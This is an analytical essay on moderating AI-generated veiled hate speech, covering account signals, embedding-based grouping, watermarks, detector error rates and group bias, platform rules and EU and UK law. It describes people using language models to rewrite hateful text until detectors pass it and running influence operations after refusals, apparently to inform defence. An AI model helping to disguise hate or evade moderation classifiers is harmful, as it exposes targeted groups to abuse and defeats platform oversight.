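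An account's earlier posts can settle whether a remark is ironic and show which accounts a platform should review first. One Instagram account produced 17 of CyberWell's 307 posts and drew 18.59% of the total views, mostly with AI-generated fake news segments. That is about 330,000 views per post, compared with about 85,000 for the others. Reviewing that account would have done more to limit exposure than reviewing 17 posts at random.

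Accounts that exist only to make a post look popular tend to have little history. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes dozens of TikTok accounts that commented on five political channels in the Philippines. They had published no videos, followed nobody and typically had between 0 and 10 followers. In another operation it describes, ChatGPT wrote 220 comments about a video attacking a Pakistani activist, and TikTok displayed 199 comments under the video, so most of the apparent public reaction probably came from one source. A genuine newcomer to TikTok can also have no followers or videos, so an empty profile is weak evidence unless something connects it to other accounts.

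Timing can provide that connection. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI found a set of X accounts that had quoted the same post within a few hours of each other. All of them were created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted little. X appears to have suspended them all independently of OpenAI, which suggests that X had also found them suspicious. But bursts of similar posts also happen without coordination. A crime in the news can prompt hundreds of people to post similar remarks about the Velmari within an hour, and some will be defending them.

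Reports from users add human judgement, but people can abuse them. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described an operation against a dissident on X. Its operators claimed to have sent the man abusive replies, provoked him into arguing back and then filed thousands of reports against his answers. OpenAI couldn't confirm the reports, but X had restricted the account. A platform that acted on the number of reports alone would punish the target of such a campaign. Moderators could read the thread to see who started the argument, and check whether the reporters were connected, since thousands of complaints might come from a single group.

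Repeated submissions can expose an attempt to find wording that passes. Shen and colleagues found that most automated methods of altering a hateful text needed more than 100 tries, all with very similar content. They suggest that detector operators monitor for such runs, but did not test this. A run of 100 submissions looks quite different from an ordinary user rewriting a blocked post twice, perhaps because the detector was wrong. Monitoring would miss the attempt if the person tested versions elsewhere and submitted only the final one.

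### Grouping posts by meaning

A language model can express one idea in many ways, so a search for identical text will miss most of the versions. A platform can instead group posts by meaning. Software converts each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with related meanings. It then groups posts whose embeddings are similar enough to pass a threshold and sends the group to a reviewer.

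Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. The invented ones below have two, and each has a length of 1, so the similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

| Post | Embedding | Similarity to the first post |
|---|---|---|
| A Velmari family moved in next door, so I bought a second padlock. | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 |
| New Velmari neighbours, so the bicycle sleeps indoors now. | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
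| Police advise residents to fit a second padlock. | (1, 0) | 0.80 |

The second value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the software groups the padlock post with the bicycle post and leaves out the police advice, although the advice shares more words with the padlock post than the bicycle post does. If the platform lowers the threshold to 0.75 to catch looser paraphrases, the software adds the police advice to the group.

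The reviewer then has to decide what the posts in the group have in common. If 30 of the accounts behind a group of 40 posts were created in the same week and posted within two hours of each other, the reviewer has good reason to suspect a campaign. If the accounts are years old and unconnected, the posts may still break the rules, but they probably come from people who share a prejudice or a joke. A reply that quotes the padlock sentence to condemn it would be in the same group, so automatically removing the whole group would also remove the objections.

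Based on the similarity scores in HateBench, a threshold of 0.85 would probably group many of the texts in which only letters or single words had changed, but miss most of the paraphrases. Missing them would often be harmless because many were no longer hateful. A model that paraphrases better might preserve the hateful meaning, but the embeddings of its paraphrases might also be more similar to those of the original texts.

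Veiled posts can also be hard to group, because a general-purpose embedding may place the padlock sentence among posts about home security, its apparent subject. Muhamad and Sari's training method, which moves a post closer to its implied claim, might help, but they developed it to classify posts one at a time. Grouping is more likely to work on batches that a model produced from a single request, since those posts usually share a subject as well as a message.

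Such batches occur. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a Russian-linked user who generated seven tweets with one prompt, six of which appeared on six different X accounts. One tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers, so audience size probably mattered more than wording. A platform that found the popular tweet could use grouping to look for the other five. OpenAI's task was easier because it had the original batch and could search for exact matches online.

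### The privacy cost

All of these methods require a platform to examine people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 10,000 accounts mention the Velmari in a month, and the platform analyses 200 earlier posts from each to find a campaign involving 40 accounts. It will process two million posts, of which 8,000 belong to the campaign. Many of the other accounts will belong to Velmari people, who mention their own community more than most people do, so the platform could end up monitoring the group its policy is supposed to protect more closely than any other.

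A government could also use the same tools to watch its critics. One user in OpenAI's June 2026 report asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store logs, download videos for analysis and send alerts about risks. A moderation system might monitor accounts in much the same way, except that it wouldn't choose people in advance. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it.

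A platform can reduce the intrusion by starting with signals that reveal little, such as posting rates and account age, and looking at someone's earlier posts only after a reviewer finds a specific reason. It can delete the embeddings of unflagged posts after a few days. It can also use account signals to decide what human reviewers see first, but remove something only if the post itself breaks the rules. These limits make slow campaigns harder to find, particularly those whose accounts post about ordinary life for months before taking up a cause. A report that OpenAI obtained from the Chinese operators recommended building up Facebook accounts in roughly this way.

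### Judging a text together with its request

The company that runs a model can read a text together with the request that produced it. The letter about school places is much less ambiguous if the user asked for something that would turn readers against Velmari families without alarming a moderator.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that analyse users' requests and evaluate the model's responses, before or after delivery. Only a check before delivery can block a response, but a later check can help investigators connect requests that look innocent on their own.

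Checking the user's request along with the model's output could make detection more accurate. In an invented example, users ask a model for 1,000 letters about school places, and 20 of the letters are veiled attacks on the Velmari. A detector given only the letters has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, close to GPT-5 mini's calculated results on veiled posts and friendly texts. It finds 10 of the attacks and flags 49 harmless letters, for a precision of 17%. Now suppose that 15 of the hostile users state their aim in the request, while 5 harmless users write requests that look suspicious. A check that judges the letter and request together, and flags exactly those 20, has a precision and recall of 75%. It misses the other five attacks because those users did not state their aim.

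Some requests to disguise text are harmless. A moderator may want disguised examples for a test, and a charity may worry that a filter will block its advice to victims of abuse. OpenAI's October 2025 report places many requests in a "gray zone", including translations that could be either innocent or abusive. The company says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated interactions. This should protect people who make one odd request, but someone who needs only one abusive letter may never show a pattern.

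A model company could share what it learns with the platform, and platforms can also share information with model companies. OpenAI began investigating a network that published political articles in Africa after a lead from Meta. A company such as Meta, which has both a social network and its own models, could in principle connect a request to the resulting post internally. This connection would be strong evidence of intent, but it would require linking private conversations to public accounts, which many users would not expect.

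### Bans and models outside anyone's control

A model company can close the account of someone who repeatedly asks for disguised hate. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, but that total covers all causes and doesn't show how many bans involved hate speech. A ban may also not keep someone away. After OpenAI banned the accounts behind the Philippine comments, it believed the same people tried several times to return.

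Users can also take a refused request elsewhere. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's documents also described operations that ran Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers, where no provider could cut off their access.

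Withdrawing an open model can also come too late. Hugging Face, the site that hosted GPT-4chan, restricted access to the model only after users had downloaded it more than 1,000 times.

The signals on the platform still work in such cases, because an account's behaviour does not depend on which model wrote its posts. According to the user's status report, platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. The posts OpenAI found got almost no engagement. This is modest evidence that platforms can disrupt a campaign whose planning a model company could not prevent. However, the evidence comes partly from the operators' own report, and the campaign's target was political, not a protected group.

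### Whether it helps to know that a model wrote the post

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies a model's output. One common design for text uses a secret key to divide the available words into two lists at each step, and nudges the model toward one list. Anyone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured list and compare that with the roughly half expected in text without a watermark.

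Suppose a watermark raises the share of words from the favoured list from 50% to 70%. A 200-word letter would then contain 140 favoured words instead of the expected 100, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million letters. A 20-word comment would contain 14 instead of 10, but about 6% of comments would contain 14 or more by chance, so a platform that flagged every such comment would wrongly label millions. Heavy rewriting also weakens the watermark, and someone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

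Other AI-text detectors look for stylistic habits and need no cooperation from the model's developer. But users can change those habits, as the scammers did with their dashes. People are not reliable judges either. On 4chan, some users insisted that GPT-4chan's bots were human, and after Kilcher removed the bots, users kept accusing each other of being bots. CyberWell's analysts had more evidence because most of their material was visual. They used platform labels, visible watermarks, flaws in the images, and captions in which users said they had used AI.

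Even a perfect detector of AI writing would identify hate speech poorly. More than half of the usable texts in HateBench were harmless, so a platform that treated them all as hateful would have a precision of 46%. Precision would be far lower on ordinary posts, since many people use a model to translate or correct their writing. If a Velmari resident used a model to answer an insult in a second language, the platform would remove the reply, but it would leave up a padlock post that someone wrote without a model.

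Provenance is more useful for finding connections between accounts. If 40 people who claim to be neighbours post comments with the same company's watermark within an hour, a reviewer has a reason to examine their accounts together. The watermark alone would not show that they were coordinating, because a popular model has millions of users. But it could add to evidence from their timing, account ages and shared message.

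## Wrongful removals and where the rules draw the line

Disguised hate speech resembles ordinary writing, so a platform that tries to catch more of it will usually flag more ordinary writing too. A detector that gives the padlock sentence a low score gives similar scores to thousands of harmless remarks about locks, neighbours and burglars, so a threshold low enough to flag that sentence also flags those remarks. A detector that recognises implied claims better could avoid this, but SoftHateBench's main scores can't show whether one does, because they leave out harmless texts.

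### One million posts

Suppose a platform checks one million posts, of which 1,000 are hateful and 999,000 are harmless. It can run its detector at a cautious setting or a sensitive one.

| | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 20% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Hateful posts flagged | 200 | 700 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 999 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 17% | 7% |
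| Review time, at one minute per flag | 20 hours | 178 hours |

The sensitive setting catches 500 more hateful posts but also flags 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 18 for each extra hateful post. Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many wrong flags because there are 999 harmless posts for every hateful one. At 70% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07% for half the flags to be correct.

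Human review prevents most of the wrongful removals. If reviewers confirm 90% of the hateful posts they see and mistake 5% of the harmless ones for hate speech, the platform would remove 630 hateful posts and about 500 harmless ones at the sensitive setting, so 56% of its removals would be correct. At the cautious setting, it would remove 180 hateful posts and about 50 harmless ones, so 78% would be correct.

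The accuracy assumed for those reviewers may be too high for disguised hate, which people also find hard to judge. If they recognise only 70% of the hateful posts and mistake 10% of the harmless ones for hate, the sensitive setting leads to 490 correct removals and 999 wrong ones. A team with 20 hours for review could check every flag from the cautious setting and see all 200 hateful posts among them. If it spent those hours on a random selection of the sensitive setting's flags, it would see only about 79 hateful posts. Reviewing the highest-scoring posts first would help, but mainly with explicit hate.

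Human reviewers can miss hate speech even when users report it. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts from May 2025 that used emojis to compare Black people to animals. Twelve people reported the post from Brazil, and 62 reported the one from Ireland. Meta's classifier labeled the Brazilian post harmless and couldn't confidently identify the language of the Irish one as English. Human reviewers then left both posts up on appeal. Meta had also sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. The company reversed its decisions only after the Board took the cases. Because the two cases were chosen for having gone wrong, they don't give an error rate, but they show that human review doesn't guarantee a careful reading.

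### Who bears the errors

Detection errors affect some groups more than others. In HateBench, Shen and colleagues found that Perspective's F1 on machine-written texts ranged from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians. Each group had about 230 texts on average, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. On posts written by people, the lowest F1 was 0.619, for posts about migrant workers. The results for sexual orientation changed direction between machine-written and human-written texts.

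| Group | Perspective's F1, machine-written texts | Perspective's F1, human-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Bisexual | 0.751 | 0.847 |
| Lesbian | 0.675 | 0.836 |
| Gay | 0.667 | 0.804 |
| Straight | 0.834 | 0.757 |

A platform therefore couldn't correct the problem with a one-time adjustment to each group's score. A low F1 score can mean that the detector misses hate against a group or that it flags harmless posts about that group. For gay people, over-flagging seems more likely, since "gay" was the word that most influenced Perspective's scores, but the published figures don't separate the two kinds of error.

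Texts about different groups also differ in their wording. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed that problem by changing only the group's name. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck that exist in identical form for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. For each template, they calculated

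excess error = error for one group − average error for the other six

and then averaged the results. If a model misses a hateful sentence about one group and catches the same sentence about the other six, the excess error for that template is 1.

A September 2026 test covered four general models from Chinese developers. Every model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95. Yet Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or 9.2%. This was 8.3 percentage points more than its average for the same statements about other groups, which was therefore about 0.9%. DeepSeek Flash had a gap of 4.4 points. The other two models had much smaller gaps, so the problem isn't inevitable.

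The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4's explanations often described a sentence expressing contempt for women as personal dislike, but described the same sentence as hostility toward a group when it named trans people. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 missed templates. A model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but they could still mislead a human reviewer. The sentences were also short and mostly explicit, so the gaps might be larger or smaller for disguised hostility.

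GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or defiant way. HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. Flagging reclaimed slurs harms people speaking within their own community.

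Counterspeech can also be wrongly flagged. MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it, or about 16%, sometimes even though its explanation identified the phrase as a quotation. Dialect may cause errors too. Wang and Song cite research going back to 2019 in which deployed classifiers flagged African American English too often. Their own test didn't vary dialect, so it can't show whether newer models do the same.

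The Oversight Board found a similar mixture of uses when it examined popular posts with the monkey emoji. Most had nothing to do with race. Among those that discussed Black people, some were dehumanising, some described racism, and some came from users who appeared to be Black and were joking about themselves. Banning the emoji would block all of these uses.

Models make errors in both directions on political argument. When Karg applied CoPE to TikTok's 2023 hate speech rule, the model was 73% confident in wrongly removing a statement that criticised immigration policy. It had made a similar error under Snapchat's rule. Hy4 made the opposite mistake and accepted a hostile generalisation about immigrants as political commentary.

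### What platforms' rules cover

Moderators can enforce only the rules their platform has. Karg uses 29 versions of nine platforms' rules, covering 2022 to 2026, from the Platform Governance Archive, hosted at the University of Bremen. One of the nine, Truth Social, has no hate speech rule. Others have changed their rules on stereotypes. According to The Future of Free Speech (2023), a group that defends free expression, YouTube's first guidelines named "malicious stereotypes" as hate speech, but the company dropped the reference in mid-2008.

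Meta's rules address implication more directly. Their introduction allows Meta to remove "ambiguous or implicit language" when further context lets it reasonably understand that a post breaks a rule. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2026) explains that comparing people to animals can break the hateful-conduct rule even when readers have to infer the comparison from emojis and context.

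The right-hand column below shows what each wording seems to imply, which may differ from what moderators do.

| Platform | Wording | Likely effect on disguised hate |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, first guidelines | Bans slurs or malicious stereotypes intended to attack or demean | Covers the padlock sentence if a moderator infers the stereotype and the intent |
| YouTube, mid-2008 | Bans speech that attacks or demeans a group | Leaves open whether an insinuation is an attack |
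| Snapchat, 2022 to 2026 | Bans content that demeans, defames or promotes discrimination | Could cover the letter about school places, but may also catch criticism of immigration policy |
| Meta, 2026 | Bans dehumanising comparisons, and allows removal of implicit language when context makes the violation clear | Covers a veiled comparison with vermin, and covers the letter only if its implied claim breaks a specific rule |
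| Truth Social | Has no hate speech rule | Leaves both examples to its general guidelines |

Many platforms have long had rules against calls for exclusion. *Characterizing Community*, a 2020 comparison, counted nine platforms with rules against exclusion or segregation and nine with rules against dehumanisation. A rule against exclusion plainly covers "keep the Velmari out". The letter about school places does not state that demand, so the moderator first has to decide that readers will infer it.

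The target's legal status can matter as much as the wording. In 2024, Meta protected refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers only from the most severe attacks, according to Reuters' *Meta's oversight board seeks public comments on hate speech moderation* (2024). Replacing "the Velmari" with "the newcomers" may therefore weaken the target's protection as well as make the post harder to detect.

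Models can apply such lists very literally. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex but not immigration status, to the instructions. The gap for women didn't clearly shrink, and Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's stated reason for some misses was that immigrants weren't on the list. A platform that writes a policy for an LLM moderator should therefore check how the model treats groups the policy leaves out.

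People who know the rules well can also disagree about them. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (September 2026) concerns a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appears to welcome refugees despite accusing them of sexual violence. Meta argued that the accusation concerned only some refugees. A majority of the Board took it to cover refugees as a group and ordered the video's removal. A minority thought that the video attacked the politician's supposed views and that political speech needs a higher threshold for removal. A detector trained on the majority's decision would learn to flag similar videos, even though the Board's members disagreed about this one.

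### Meta's changes since January 2025

Meta announced a major change to its moderation policy on 7 January 2025. Mark Zuckerberg scaled back moderation on immigration and transgender identity, Oversight Board members write in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. The Board criticised Meta for acting "hastily" and showing no sign of having considered the effect on human rights, according to The Guardian's *Meta ‘hastily’ changed moderation policy with little regard to impact* (2025).

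Meta has also changed how it enforces its rules. Its systems used to remove hateful-conduct violations that they detected themselves, but Meta told the Board that removals now depend on reports from users and trusted partners, although it may still act without a report in countries in crisis. Its classifiers also prioritise explicit violations to limit wrongful removals. Both choices protect harmless speech but leave disguised hate up more often, because a reader has to understand a veiled post and report it.

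In February 2026, the Board also said that Meta was using language models to give a second opinion on posts that other systems had flagged for removal. This can prevent the removal of harmless posts, but it can't find veiled hate speech that no system flagged. In the example of one million posts, it could improve precision at the cautious setting but would still miss at least 800 hateful posts. Meta has since given AI a much larger share of content review.

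Hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025, according to a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate. Hutchinson (2026) covers the report in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*. The rise is consistent with weaker enforcement, but news events can also increase hostility, so the count alone can't show how much of it Meta's changes caused.

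### Duties in the EU and the UK

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and to reduce them through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. These risks include both the spread of illegal content and damage to free expression, so a platform can't satisfy the law just by removing more content. The Act leaves the definition of illegal hate speech to other EU and national laws.

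The Oversight Board's *Reasonable proportionate and effective* (2025) proposes judging such measures by a three-part test from human rights law. A restriction must follow a clear rule (legality), serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The legality requirement is especially difficult to meet for implied hate, because people must be able to tell in advance what a rule forbids.

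Large platforms including Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube have also signed a European Commission code of conduct on hate speech, according to the data site Voronoi. The code covers illegal hate speech, and the letter about school places would probably be legal in most countries.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risk of illegal content, including material that stirs up racial or religious hatred, and to take proportionate steps against it. A service should treat content as illegal when it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the required state of mind. That is hard to infer from one ambiguous sentence. To protect children, the Act also covers some legal content that is abusive or hateful. The Alan Turing Institute's *Understanding online hate*, written for the regulator Ofcom, warns of a lack of consensus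 about what online hate is.

These laws leave most decisions about veiled hostility to the platforms' own rules.

### The dispute over inferred meaning

Supporters of moderating indirect hostility argue that a rule against explicit words misses much of the problem. The linguist Matthias J. Becker led a project that annotated more than 300,000 comments from mainstream websites in English, French and German. In an interview, he said that hate in politically moderate settings often takes the form of codes, allusions and indirect speech (Hendrix, 2026, *Matthias J. Becker on the Launch of Digital Hate Review*). If so, a platform that removes only slurs would be least effective in the places where ordinary readers spend their time.

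CyberWell (2026) welcomed the Board's emoji decision for similar reasons. In an October comment to the Board, it argued that jokes, disclaimers and coded words can make harmful posts look benign when a moderator lacks context, and asked companies to test whether language models can interpret them. Prompt-based obfuscation strengthens this argument because, if the rules cover only explicit hate, anyone with a language model can comply with them and still publish the same hostile claim.

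The Future of Free Speech's *Scope Creep* criticises the growth of platforms' hate speech rules and the power it gives private companies over the speech of billions of people. Advocates of free expression also object that removing a post for its implied meaning punishes the writer for something they didn't write. SoftHateBench lends this objection some support, because annotators accepted only 64% of its veiled posts although a model had written them all to carry a hostile position. Ordinary writers aren't assigned a position to express, so a moderator has even less reason to be confident about what they meant.

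Contested political phrases make the problem worse. In 2024, the Board ruled that Meta shouldn't automatically remove posts containing the pro-Palestinian phrase "from the river to the sea", because a blanket ban would hinder protected political speech, according to Arab News' *Meta body rules pro-Palestine phrase ‘from the river to the sea’* (2024). Khan (2026), in *How Hate Frames Target Marginalized Communities and Police Dissent*, published by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, also warns that regulation can suppress dissent while leaving supremacist violence intact.

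Both sides can accept that veiled hostility exists and does harm, but they disagree about whether a moderator can identify it reliably enough to remove it. The lower the false-positive rate on harmless texts that resemble it, such as the head teacher's letter, the stronger the case for enforcement. However, *Content Moderation by LLM (2024)* argues that accuracy shouldn't be the only measure because hard cases involve unavoidable trade-offs, and that the people governed by moderation must also see it as legitimate.

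The Oversight Board has tried to take both concerns seriously in its work on language models. When Meta announced its move to more advanced models in March 2026, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They also warned that such systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results. By October, the Board had received early, confidential access to Meta's system for its research. That may lead to better guidance, but outside researchers still can't check the system's errors.

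Political bias is a further concern. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that when models gave opinions about governments, they were more likely to support permissive ones, for unclear reasons. The study examined what models write, so it doesn't show whether they also judge political posts unevenly.

### Labels, reduced reach and review

A platform can take milder action than removal, and milder action needs less certainty. If p is the probability that a flagged post is hateful, B the benefit of acting on a hateful post, and C the cost of acting on a harmless one, then acting is worthwhile when

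p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose a platform considers a wrongful removal three times as bad as leaving a hateful post up. With B = 1 and C = 3, it should remove a post only if p is above 75%. A message asking the author to reconsider does less good, say B = 0.2, but takes an innocent author only a few seconds, say C = 0.01, so it is worthwhile when p is above about 5%. The sensitive setting's flags, which are correct 7% of the time, would justify a message but not removal.

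The Board recommends this kind of prompt for ambiguous cases, and Instagram already notifies some users that it has flagged their comment and lets them delete it. But a hostile user also learns from the notice that the disguise failed, and could ask a language model for another version and try again. A platform should therefore limit how many of these notices one user can receive about similar posts.

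The rules of X, TikTok, LinkedIn and Truth Social all name outcomes lighter than removal. Reducing a post's reach is lighter than removing it, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate. If the platform halves the audience of every post the sensitive setting flags, and the posts have similar audiences, harmless posts lose as many views as if 4,995 of them had been removed, and hateful posts lose as many as if 350 had been removed. The author of a restricted post may never notice and so never appeal, although the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a post's visibility.

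Labels work best when they state something a platform can check. If the councillor's video hadn't broken the hateful-conduct rule, most of the Board would have given it a "High Risk AI" label, which describes the video's origin without interpreting what the speaker meant. One minority preferred a milder label, and another would have removed the video, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice. A label calling the padlock sentence "possibly hateful" would be much harder to defend, and it might explain the insult to readers who had missed it. The Board considered the meaning of the emoji posts clear and decided that labels and warning screens wouldn't give enough protection.

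Human review remains the best safeguard for posts that depend on context, but it is expensive, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful to reviewers, as ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025) points out. A platform could save time by sending reviewers only the posts on which a model reports low confidence. This would work tolerably for GLM and DeepSeek, whose confidence was a good guide to their errors in Wang and Song's test. But MiniMax reported at least 90% confidence in 84% of its wrong answers, so reviewers would not see most of its mistakes.

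Before removing a post for what it implies, a moderator could write down the implied claim and the rule it breaks, and the platform could send both to the author. If a moderator read a head teacher's request for a classroom as a demand to keep Velmari families out, the head teacher would then know which reading to dispute.
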